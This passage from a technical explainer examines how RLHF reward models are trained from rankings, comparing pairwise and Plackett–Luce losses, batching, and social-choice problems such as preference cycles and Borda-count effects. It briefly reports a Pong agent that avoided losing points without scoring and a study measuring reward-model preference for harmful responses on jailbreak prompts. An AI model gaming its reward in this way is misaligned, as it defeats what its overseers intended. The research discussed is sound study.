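| Plackett–Luce | A, B, C, D | +0.356 | +0.098 | −0.063 | −0.391 |
| Plackett–Luce | A, C, B, D | +0.356 | −0.783 | +0.668 | −0.241 |

With the pairwise loss, the swap changes only the pushes on B and C. With Plackett–Luce, it also weakens the push on D, even though D is last in both rankings. In the final choice, D now loses to B, whose score is 1, instead of to C, whose score is 0. The model already gives B a fairly high probability of beating D, so the correction is smaller. The push on A stays the same because the labeller picks A before the two rankings differ.

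Training can apply these pushes to the scores only by changing the network's parameters, which all the responses share. A step that raises C's score may also raise the scores of other responses with similar hidden states, including responses to other prompts. This sharing lets the reward model score text that no labeller has read, but it also spreads the effect of a mistaken label.

Some developers also use the strength of a preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the score difference, making the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), and used a larger margin for stronger preferences. With m = 1, the margin would cancel B's lead of 1 over C, so p would fall to 0.5 and the push would grow from 0.269 to 0.5. According to Lambert's textbook, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

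### Why InstructGPT kept each prompt's comparisons together

Networks train on small batches of examples, and developers normally shuffle the dataset first. When Ouyang and colleagues treated every comparison as a separate example and shuffled them all, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning it started to memorise its training comparisons and became worse at predicting new ones.

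Their explanation is that a single pass still trained the model on each response several times. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons. Shuffling spreads these across different batches, so the network updates on the same text up to eight times. The reward model was very sensitive to this repetition. Several passes over the data quickly worsened its predictions on held-out comparisons, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

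The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses are also partly redundant. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C, so the third comparison adds no information. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits, roughly half of what 36 independent yes-or-no answers could.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore treat all the comparisons from a prompt as a single batch element. The network scores each response once, the program computes every pairwise loss from those scores, and the pushes add up before any parameter changes. In the example, losing to A pushes B down by 0.269 and beating C pushes it up by 0.269. These cancel, leaving only the small upward push from beating D. If the comparisons were shuffled instead, the network would make the two opposite changes at different times.

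Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. With this grouping, the reward model no longer overfitted in one pass over the data, and its accuracy and loss on held-out data were much better. Training also took less computation because the network processed each response only once.

Dividing a prompt's summed loss by its number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2, gives every prompt the same weight. In a plain sum, a prompt with nine responses would have six times the weight of a prompt with four, because it yields six times as many comparisons. The Plackett–Luce loss uses all K scores at once, so it keeps a prompt's responses together automatically.

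### The level of the scores is arbitrary

The four numbers in each row of the table of pushes add up to zero, apart from rounding. Neither loss pushes all the scores up or down together, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

For a pair this is easy to see, since (r_B + c) − (r_C + c) = r_B − r_C. In the Plackett–Luce formula, adding c to every score multiplies every strength by exp(c). The factor appears in the numerator and in each term of the denominator, so it cancels:

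exp(c) exp(r_A) / (exp(c) exp(r_A) + exp(c) exp(r_B) + …) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + …)

Scores of 102, 101, 100 and 99 give the same factors as before (0.644, 0.665 and 0.731) and the same losses (1.161 and 0.207).

The Plackett–Luce formula does not determine the absolute level of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula, but the same chapter says that listwise models "learn absolute reward scale", while pairwise models learn only differences in reward. If "scale" here means the level of the scores, the claim about listwise models is wrong.

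If "scale" means how far apart the scores are, the claim is partly right, but it applies equally to pairs. Doubling the scores to 4, 2, 0 and −2 cuts the Plackett–Luce loss from 1.161 to 0.415 and the average pairwise loss from 0.207 to 0.070. With this one ranking as the only data, both losses would keep falling as the scores moved further apart. Disagreement between labellers limits this spread. If 73.1% of them choose B over C and the rest choose C, widening the gap between the scores of B and C beyond 1 raises the loss on the minority's choices more than it lowers the loss on the majority's.

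The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. If the best response to one prompt scores 2 and the best response to another scores 5, the rankings provide no direct evidence that the second response is better. Sharing parameters across prompts may limit these differences in the constant, but neither loss corrects them.

Developers who want the scores to have a fixed zero point have to choose it. Before the reinforcement learning stage, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by a constant so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. Developers can also penalise the reward model during training when its average score drifts away from 0. Either way, the zero point is a convention, so a response with a positive score isn't necessarily good.

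The same gap exists in medical statistics. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that the Plackett–Luce formula has the same form as the formula used to fit the Cox model of survival times. The Cox formula depends on the order in which patients die, and the baseline risk they all share cancels out, just as the constant does here. Statisticians who want the baseline have to use the actual survival times to estimate it separately. Nagpal suggests doing the equivalent for reward models by adding ratings of individual responses.

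## Does ranking many outputs teach more than comparing two?

A labeller who ranks nine responses has more to read than one who compares two, but in theory provides much more information. The ranking can be used whole, with the Plackett–Luce loss, or split into pairs and used with the pairwise loss, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. In theory, the choice of loss makes a small difference, but experiments have not shown a consistent advantage for Plackett–Luce.

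### The value of a longer ranking

Both effects can be calculated exactly in the simple case where all the responses to a prompt are equally good, rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, and the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The table shows how many separate two-response comparisons are needed, in a large dataset, to estimate the weights as precisely as one labeller's feedback on K responses.

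| Feedback and loss | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response only | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 1 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce loss | 1 | 3.8 | 12.3 |

Picking the best of n equally good responses is worth 2(n − 1)/n pairwise comparisons. Ranking four responses means picking the best of four, then of the remaining three, then of the remaining two, so with the Plackett–Luce loss the ranking is worth 1.5 + 1.33 + 1 = 3.83 comparisons. With the pairwise loss, a ranking of K responses is worth 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) comparisons, or 3.6 for K = 4. This is lower because the pairwise loss treats overlapping comparisons as independent.

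Going from two responses to nine therefore multiplies the information by more than ten with either loss, and the Plackett–Luce loss adds another 14%. Part of the gain comes from having the labeler read more responses. Nine responses would make four and a half separate pairs, so the ranking gives roughly two and a half times as much information per response read as separate pairs would. These figures change when the responses differ in quality.

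Picking only the best response from a list never teaches more than two pairwise comparisons would, however long the list. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves a related result for a learner that chooses which options to show and tries to find the best one. If the learner sees only the winner of each group, larger groups do not reduce the order of magnitude of the number of rounds it needs. According to *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), seeing the top m options in order cuts the number of rounds by about a factor of m.

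*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses a simpler argument. Eight of the nine responses can be split into four pairs that share no responses, and under Plackett–Luce the results of those pairs are independent. One ranking therefore gives at least four independent comparisons.

Simulations of driving and spacecraft landing support the same conclusion. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), an algorithm that learned from full rankings of three options did as well as one that learned from only the favourite out of five. By the formulas above, a full ranking of three is worth 2.3 comparisons and a favourite out of five is worth 1.6.

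### What the theorems say about the two losses

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analysed both losses in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, without requiring the responses to be equally good. They keep the other assumptions of the simple case, with d features, and require the features and weights to be bounded. With n rankings, and leaving out a regularisation term, they prove that each of these bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

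- split into pairs: error ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))
- Plackett–Luce: error ≤ C √(K⁴(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

The error is the distance between the estimated and true weights, measured only along the directions in which the compared responses differ. C is a constant. γ shrinks quickly as the possible range of scores widens, and it differs somewhat between the two bounds. Both bounds fall with the square root of n, so halving either one takes four times as many rankings.

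Zhu and colleagues' third result compares the errors themselves, rather than bounds on them, when n is large. The Plackett–Luce estimate then has a smaller variance than the estimate from splitting, because maximum likelihood with the correct model makes the best use of the data. The bounds seem to favour splitting, since the K⁴ makes the second one larger by a factor of K², or 81 for nine responses. But they are only upper limits on the error, and Zhu and colleagues think the extra factor comes from a loose proof.

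They checked this in simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. The Plackett–Luce estimate had the smaller error for both K = 4 and K = 9, and the gap was larger for K = 9. In a real reward model the features also change during training, which the theorems don't cover.

Longer rankings do not solve the problem of responses that rarely appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons people make. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score solves the problem in this case.

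### Comparing the losses in practice

A ranking loss can also train the language model directly, with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) replacing the reward model's score, where π_ref is a frozen reference model and β is a constant. When the loss compares pairs, this method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Preference ranking optimisation (PRO), published by Song and colleagues in 2024, was an early attempt to train a language model on whole rankings with a Plackett–Luce-type loss.

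In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) treated PRO as the Plackett–Luce version of DPO and compared it with DPO on all the pairs from the same lists. They sampled eight responses per prompt and ranked them with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Google's PaLM 2 judged the trained models' outputs against the datasets' own target responses. In a smaller experiment, they used human rankings of three responses from the OpenAssistant dataset.

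In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) had Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked the responses with a publicly available reward model. GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for answer length.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, also used lists of five and the same reward model, but the responses came from five different language models. They used a rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) to measure how closely the order of a trained model's probabilities for the responses matched the reward model's order.

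The most direct test of the losses on a reward model comes from robotics. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They trained one reward model on the full rankings and another on the pairs, then used each to train the robot.

| Study | Who ranked | Responses or images | Measure | Pairs | Plackett–Luce |
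|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Reward model | 8 | Win rate | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, dialogue | Reward model | 8 | Win rate | 44.8% | 43.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenAssistant | People | 3 | Win rate | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Tang and Feng, top two places of the ranking | Reward model | 5 | Length-controlled win rate | 33.0% | 40.1% |
| Haldar and colleagues, smallest model | Reward model | 5 | Rank correlation | 0.100 | 0.113 |
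| Katkuri and colleagues, average of nine set-ups | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 5 | Task success | 54% | 52% |

Only the OpenAssistant row uses human rankings, and its test set had 155 prompts, so the gap of two percentage points is three prompts. In the robotics study, splitting the rankings did better in six of the nine set-ups. The largest difference favoured keeping them whole, 26% against 7% for pressing a button with five images, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Katkuri and colleagues also describe a 2025 paper by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can improve learning under Plackett–Luce but got better practical results by splitting them.

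Only Tang and Feng found a large gap in favour of Plackett–Luce. Training on all the pairs took them 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for Plackett–Luce. The top two places of a five-way ranking imply seven pairs, and the long training time suggests that the program processed each pair as a separate example. That would repeat the same outputs across examples, and similar repetition made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. The gap may therefore be due to how they grouped the pairs as well as to the loss.

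Haldar and colleagues trained with both losses for the same number of steps, but may not have used the same number of responses for each. On their other two models, Plackett–Luce was better by about 0.005, and on one of them this difference was no larger than the uncertainty from rerunning the training.

### Whether longer lists help in practice

In Liu and colleagues' summarisation tests, most losses, including DPO on all pairs, did better with lists longer than two. Tang and Feng's results depend on the judge and the measure. They compared ordinary DPO on the best and worst of five responses with a loss that used only the best of the same five. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate rose from 40.2% with DPO to 48.1% with the other loss, but the length-controlled rate barely changed (41.2% to 41.3%), so longer answers may explain much of the raw gain.

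DPO won 25.9% of comparisons and the best-of-five loss won 25.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The DPO baseline isn't a pure test of learning from two responses, because finding the best and worst requires a ranking of five.

The robotics study held the number of queries fixed instead. At each round of training, GPT-5.6 Luna judged either four pairs or four longer lists. Pairs led to an average success rate of 55% across the three tasks, about the same as the longer lists. This is despite the fact that a ranking of five should contain several times as much information as one comparison. Each set-up had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from longer lists. GPT-5.6 Luna may also have made more mistakes when it had more images to compare.

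Haldar and colleagues' main contribution is a new family of ranked losses that treat higher-ranked and lower-ranked responses as samples from two distributions and train the model to tell them apart. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, models trained with one version beat the models they started from 55% to 95% of the time, compared with 49% to 69% for Plackett–Luce, an older ranked loss. This favours the new loss, but the win rates include no model trained on pairs, so they don't show that ranking itself helped.

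### How much better one response is

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the responses are in quality. Liu and colleagues compare three responses with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to three with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The Plackett–Luce loss treats the two lists identically. Liu and colleagues' loss, LiPO-λ, splits each list into pairs and gives a pair more weight when its labels are further apart and when swapping the two responses would affect the top of the list more. If both lists are currently in the same order, the pair of best and worst responses gets about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

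Human raters compared outputs from models trained with the three losses. For summaries, they preferred LiPO-λ's output 40% of the time, compared with 19% for equally weighted pairs and 16% for Plackett–Luce. For dialogue, they preferred LiPO-λ's output 27% of the time and each of the others 20%. In the remaining cases, they had no single preference. Changing how the pairs were weighted therefore helped more than switching to Plackett–Luce, though LiPO-λ also had the advantage of the reward model's numerical labels.

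People could supply some of this information without giving a rating. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks the comparisons instead of the responses. If a labeller picks A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds, the quicker choice probably reflects a stronger preference. The loss applies the Plackett–Luce formula to the score differences, with r_A − r_B ranked first, r_C − r_D second and a fixed 0 last. Including the 0 makes training push both differences above zero. With a single comparison, the loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

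Labellers work at different speeds, so the method compares response times only within groups such as one person's answers. With simulated choices and response times, it matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage. Kaufmann and colleagues also report gains on language data, using agreement between annotators as the sign of a strong preference.

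### Noise in the middle places

People asked for a full ranking may know which responses are best and worst but have to guess at the order of the rest. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation that people compare no more than seven options, while InstructGPT's longest lists had nine.

If two responses are equally good, labellers will order them more or less at random, and a model trained with either loss will learn to give them similar scores, as it should. Random ordering does more damage when tired labellers guess between responses of clearly different quality, because the model then learns scores that are too close together.

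Tang and Feng tested how much of the ranking is worth using. They kept the lists at five responses and changed how many places the loss took into account:

| Places used | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| First | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| First two | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| First three | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| All | 39.9% | 37.4% |

Using the full ranking was hardly better than using the winner alone, and the differences on Arena-Hard are within the margin of error. Haldar and colleagues, however, found that both the rank correlation and the choice of the top response kept improving as they ranked more responses. But they kept only lists in which the reward model's scores were well separated, which removes many of the difficult comparisons.

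The loss that did best in most of their win-rate tests also gives the middle place little influence. In a list of five, its net weights on the responses, from best to worst, are +0.40, +0.26, +0.07, −0.19 and −0.54. In both studies, any noise in the middle came from a reward model's errors, so neither shows how much guessing by human rankers would matter.

Tunstall and colleagues avoided ranking the middle responses when they built Zephyr, a chat model that Hugging Face released in 2023. For each prompt, they had four responses scored by GPT-4. They paired the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three, then trained on that pair with DPO. For the career prompt, C would be paired with A, B or D.

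Pairing the best response with a random loser discards five of the six comparisons, but across thousands of prompts the losers still include responses from every lower rank. Tunstall and colleagues chose a random loser over the worst response because it made the pairs more varied and the two responses in each pair harder to tell apart. Discarding most of a ranking is easier to justify when GPT-4 produced it than when a person did.

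### Near-copies on the list

Under the Plackett–Luce model, the odds of choosing A over C depend only on the scores of those two responses, whatever else is on the list. Near-copies of a response can break this assumption, and a language model may well produce some when it answers the same prompt several times.

Suppose that half of labellers prefer A to C and half prefer C to A. A third response, C′, is C with a few words changed. Labellers who like A rank it first, and the others rank it last. Everyone orders C and C′ at random. A and C should have equal scores, because each beats the other half the time, but only one of these methods gives that result:

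| Training data and loss | A's score minus C's | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings, split into pairs | 0 | 50% |
| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce loss | −0.25 | 44% |
| First choices only, Plackett–Luce loss | +0.69 | 67% |

If the loss uses only first choices, C and C′ split the vote and A looks twice as popular as either. With full rankings, the labellers who put C or C′ first also put the other one ahead of A, which more than cancels the effect of the split vote. The pairwise loss compares A and C alone, so C′ doesn't affect that comparison. Plackett–Luce is more efficient when its assumptions hold, but in this example it gives a biased estimate, while splitting the rankings into pairs does not.

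Plackett–Luce belongs to a larger family of choice models called random utility models (*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, 2026). Some models in this family drop the assumption by letting similar options share random noise.

Tang and Feng got their best results with another alternative, a version of the Mallows model, in which the chance of choosing a response depends only on its place in an underlying order. If each place is half as likely to be chosen as the one above it, the odds of choosing A over C are 2 to 1 when they are adjacent and 4 to 1 when B is between them.

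Training with the Mallows loss on the top two places in rankings of five responses gave a raw win rate of 53.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.7% for Plackett–Luce. But the Mallows loss also beat DPO on single pairs, by 48.7% to 40.2%, and a pair has no third response that could affect the choice. Its advantage may therefore come from how it handles labels that contradict the model's scores. If the model scores the rejected response 3 points higher than the preferred one, the gradient on the score difference has size 0.953 under Bradley–Terry and 0.045 under the Mallows loss, apart from a factor that varies by prompt.

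Tang and Feng's data could not show how near-copies affect human choices, because their reward model scores each response separately. Adding the near-copy C′ to a list therefore never changes the order of A and C.

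## Is training the reward model supervised learning?

Training the reward model is supervised learning by nearly any definition. The reward model predicts labellers' choices instead of writing responses, so the four tests can give a different result for it than for the language model. The serious objections are about what the scores mean when people disagree, and they matter more for how far to trust a reward model than for what to call its training.

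### The four tests

A label such as "C over A" gives the correct answer to a network that predicts choices, so the feedback is instructive in Sutton and Barto's sense. Training also aims to match the labels, rather than to produce high scores. Raising every score by the same amount would not reduce the loss, because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

The other two tests need more care. Labellers usually compare text that a language model wrote, but that model is not the learner at this step, and people still supply the labels. Christiano and colleagues did let the learner influence its own data. They trained an ensemble of three reward predictors and showed people the pairs of clips on which the three disagreed most. This is active learning, so it still counts as supervised. (In some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.)

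The dataset is fixed within one round of training, but it usually grows over a whole project. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches to labellers and retraining the reward model on everything collected so far. Christiano and colleagues ran labelling and training in parallel, and got poor results when they used only comparisons from the start of training. In the game Pong, that version sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to very long rallies. The policy had moved into situations that the early comparisons didn't cover. Similarly, a spam filter needs new labels when spammers change their wording, but each retraining is still supervised learning.

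Researchers who work on the method mostly call this step supervised learning. Christiano et al. and Stiennon et al. both say they fit the reward model by supervised learning, and Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the step a supervised learning problem with preferences as labels. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury et al. (2025) describe it as "nothing other than solving a standard logistic regression / classification problem". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats it as logistic regression on reward differences.

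Researchers also test reward models as they would any classifier. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the comparisons for each predictor, and adjusted the regularisation to keep the loss on those between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no customer whose prompts were in the training set also appeared in the test set. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes new reward models trained, without a policy, on the labelled summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published. A model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with the human labels 64.8% of the time, within the range of 57.4% to 67.5% that Stiennon and colleagues had reported for that size.

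### Search engines had the same problem

A search engine has to put the most relevant documents for a query at the top. In the late 1980s, researchers began training programs to do this from human relevance judgements, and the field became known as learning to rank. Some methods predict a grade for each document, others predict which of two documents is more relevant, and others fit a whole ordered list. The pairwise methods treat ranking as binary classification.

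RankNet, which Microsoft Research developed in 2005, gives each document a score and passes the difference between two scores through the logistic function. The pairwise reward model does the same, with a prompt as the query and responses as the documents. ListMLE, from 2008, maximises the Plackett–Luce probability of a whole list. Stiennon and colleagues say that their approach to reward modelling came from learning to rank.

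The statistics are older still. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the logistic regression version of the Bradley–Terry model to Springall, who in 1973 made each competitor's score a weighted sum of known features. Preference learning, the wider field that deals with comparisons and rankings, has also relied mainly on supervised methods.

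Learning to rank is not always supervised. A search engine can use reinforcement learning, for instance, by trying different orders and learning from users' clicks. RankNet counts as supervised because it learns from a set of examples that people have already judged, and a reward model does the same.

### Nobody labels the score

A comparison shows that a labeller preferred C to A, but it doesn't give C a score, such as 2.1. Liu, Shi and Sun call the reward latent, meaning that nobody observes it and it has to be inferred from people's choices. If supervised learning requires a label for the number that the network outputs, then training a reward model isn't supervised learning, because the reward has no label.

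Ordinary logistic regression would fail that requirement as well. A hospital using it to predict recovery has records of which patients recovered, but not of their log-odds of recovery, which the regression computes first. Unsupervised learning can also involve hidden quantities, such as the cluster each customer belongs to. But a reward model is trained to predict an outcome recorded in its data, the labeller's choice, and unsupervised learning has no such outcome.

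Unusually, developers then discard the prediction and keep the hidden score. The labels determine that score less precisely than the prediction. Raising a predicted probability from 50% to 51% requires increasing the score difference by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% requires an increase of 0.70. A network can therefore predict one-sided comparisons almost perfectly and still be considerably wrong about how much better the winner is. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's score differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality because of this problem.

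Their proof also assumes that labellers' errors follow the logistic distribution behind the Bradley–Terry formula. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, as in Thurstone's rival 1927 model, a 73.1% preference would imply a score difference of 0.62 instead of 1, and a 95.3% preference would imply 1.67 instead of 3. The labels are the same in both cases, so the spacing of the scores depends partly on which distribution is assumed.

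### A preference may have no correct answer

The reward model's task is to predict which output a labeller chose. This has a definite answer even when the choice was a matter of taste, such as between blunt and gentle career advice, where it seems odd to call either preference correct.

Predicting labellers well can mean copying their biases. In experiments in *From Constitutions to Control*, standard reward models trained on preference labels with a gender bias largely reproduced it. The paper compares this to a known case in health care, where using spending as a stand-in for medical need led to racial disparities in who received resources. The fault there was in the choice of label, and the method was still supervised. Ouyang and colleagues are careful to describe InstructGPT as following the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

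### Three people who go round in a circle

The objection from pooled labels is harder to answer. Suppose that three people rank three responses:

- the first person: A, B, C
- the second person: B, C, A
- the third person: C, A, B

Suppose three people rank outputs A, B and C, and two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores can represent each person's ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which no three scores can represent. Cai and Zheng (2026) discuss this problem, known as Condorcet's paradox, in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* as a reason why a single score can't capture everyone's preferences.

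The three responses are in identical positions, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores and every comparison a probability of 50%. The average loss is log 2 = 0.693. A model that predicted the real two-to-one split on each pair would do better:

−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.637

Neither more data nor training on whole rankings would close this gap. The best Plackett–Luce fit to whole rankings also has equal scores, so it gives each of the six possible orders a probability of 1/6. Its loss is log 6 = 1.792, although a loss of log 3 = 1.099 is attainable.

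The gap is a case of misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model can match the data. Fitting a straight line to a curve is also misspecification, but it is still regression. A different supervised model would remove the gap. A network that read both responses together and returned a probability, instead of two separate scores, could learn all three two-to-one splits and reach 0.637.

There is still no best response for such a network to identify. Nash learning from human feedback, which Cai and Zheng describe, instead aims for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. In the example, that policy would choose A, B and C a third of the time each. If the three responses have equal scores, this mixture scores no higher than always answering A, even though A loses to C two times out of three.

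It isn't clear how common such cycles are in real preference data. But Swamy and colleagues accept that the Bradley–Terry assumption isn't reasonable for labels pooled from many raters, even though they use it for most of their analysis.

### What the scores add up to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a reward model learns in such cases. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they had. They prove that when there is hidden context, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means a response's average chance of beating the others.

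At the best fit, the upward and downward pushes on each response's score balance, so the model's predicted wins for that response, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ordering responses by score is the same as ordering them by average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a network that can give any response any score.

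This order can contradict a majority. Suppose that three labellers rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against the others | Average | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B gets the highest score because it beats C by so much. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known weakness of Borda voting that reward models inherit. One could also defend the result, since nobody ranks B last and two people rank A last.

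Labellers who understood this could exploit it. If two of A's three supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 50% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting is known for giving voters an incentive to misreport their preferences. The usual picture of supervised learning includes a source that labels examples as well as it can, but not a labeller with a stake in the outcome.

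Neither the majority nor the Borda count reflects how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grants is worth 10 points to each of the poorest 20% of users and −1 point to each of the others. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grants out. If the mention were worth only 2 points to each of the poorest users, the average would be −0.4, but every comparison would come out the same.

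No algorithm can distinguish these two cases using comparisons alone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also show that the scores do follow the order of average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently. Regression on numerical ratings would recover the average too, but only if labellers could report benefits on a common scale, and they tend to use rating scales differently.

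Labellers judged half of Anthropic's public preference data for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

| Training data | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
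|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

To fix this, they have the reward model return a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In the better version, judging responses by the bottom 1% of that range cut the harmful preferences to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. This model learns from the same labelled comparisons by maximum likelihood, so training it is still supervised learning.

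### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) judged reward models by two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone ranks one response above another, the final ranking must too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, and the scoring function can produce that ranking, it must be the result. They proved that when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss fails both standards, as does any other loss of the usual convex kind.

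Their counterexample has three responses, a, b and c, with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and a near-copy of each. One group ranks a and its copy first and c and its copy last, and a smaller group does the reverse. Everyone prefers c′, the copy of c, to c itself. c′ has a slightly lower value than c on the first feature and a higher value on the second, by a much smaller amount.

If the groups are 60% and 40% and the copies are very close, the best fit puts a weight of about 0.27 on the first feature and almost none on the second. Those weights suit the many comparisons between a, b and c, but they score c′ below c, even though everybody prefers c′. This mistake adds almost nothing to the loss because the two responses are so close, and correcting it would make the fit to the other comparisons worse.

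A model with unrestricted scores would follow the Borda count and respect a unanimous preference, though it could still contradict a majority. Real reward models fall in between, because training also changes the features. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Their replacement rule considers only the responses that a linear score can put first without overriding a unanimous preference. It picks the one that wins the most head-to-head majorities, then fills the later places in the same way. The rule meets both standards, but it needs at least an estimate of the majority view on every pair, and many datasets have only one label per pair. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions a less drastic fix from 2025, which reweights the Bradley–Terry loss to make it robust to near-copies.

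Ge and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood is appropriate when people make noisy estimates of a common truth, and a voting rule when their values differ. This is a good argument about which loss to use, but it doesn't show that the fitting isn't supervised, since the same calculation can be both a regression and a way of counting votes.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model can pick the best response as long as it ranks responses in the true order, even if its probabilities are wrong. They call this order consistency. Bradley–Terry is one way to get it, and they propose a simpler one that ignores the pairing. They label every winner 1 and every loser 0, train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, and use its log-odds as the score. This is plainly supervised learning, since the classifier is trained on labelled examples. They compared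 the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs and report that the classifier is an effective alternative.

They also prove that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy labels will mostly agree with the true order. But the proof requires agreement above 85%, and the ceiling estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labellers was at most 83.6%. The proof also assumes that a true order exists, so it doesn't apply to the three people in the cycle.

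A reward model that puts responses in the right order can still be wrong about which mixture of them is better. If three responses have true rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, always giving the middle one earns 1.5, while alternating between the best and the worst earns 1 on average. A reward model that scored them 2, 0.5 and 0 would have the order right, but it would rate alternating higher, at 1 compared with 0.5. This matters whenever training has to choose between mixtures of responses.

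Barto and Dietterich denied that learning to order points is equivalent to supervised learning, but the problem they considered included the search for the function's peak. In RLHF, that search happens in the next stage, and the reward model's training ends once it predicts the labels well.

### Two rival names

Some researchers prefer the term weak supervision, a kind of supervised learning in which the labels are noisier, coarser or less direct than the target. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, keeps most of Christiano and colleagues' design but replaces fixed preferences with preferences on a scale. The term fits if the target is the score, since a comparison gives only indirect evidence about it, but fits less well if the target is the labeller's choice, which the label records exactly.

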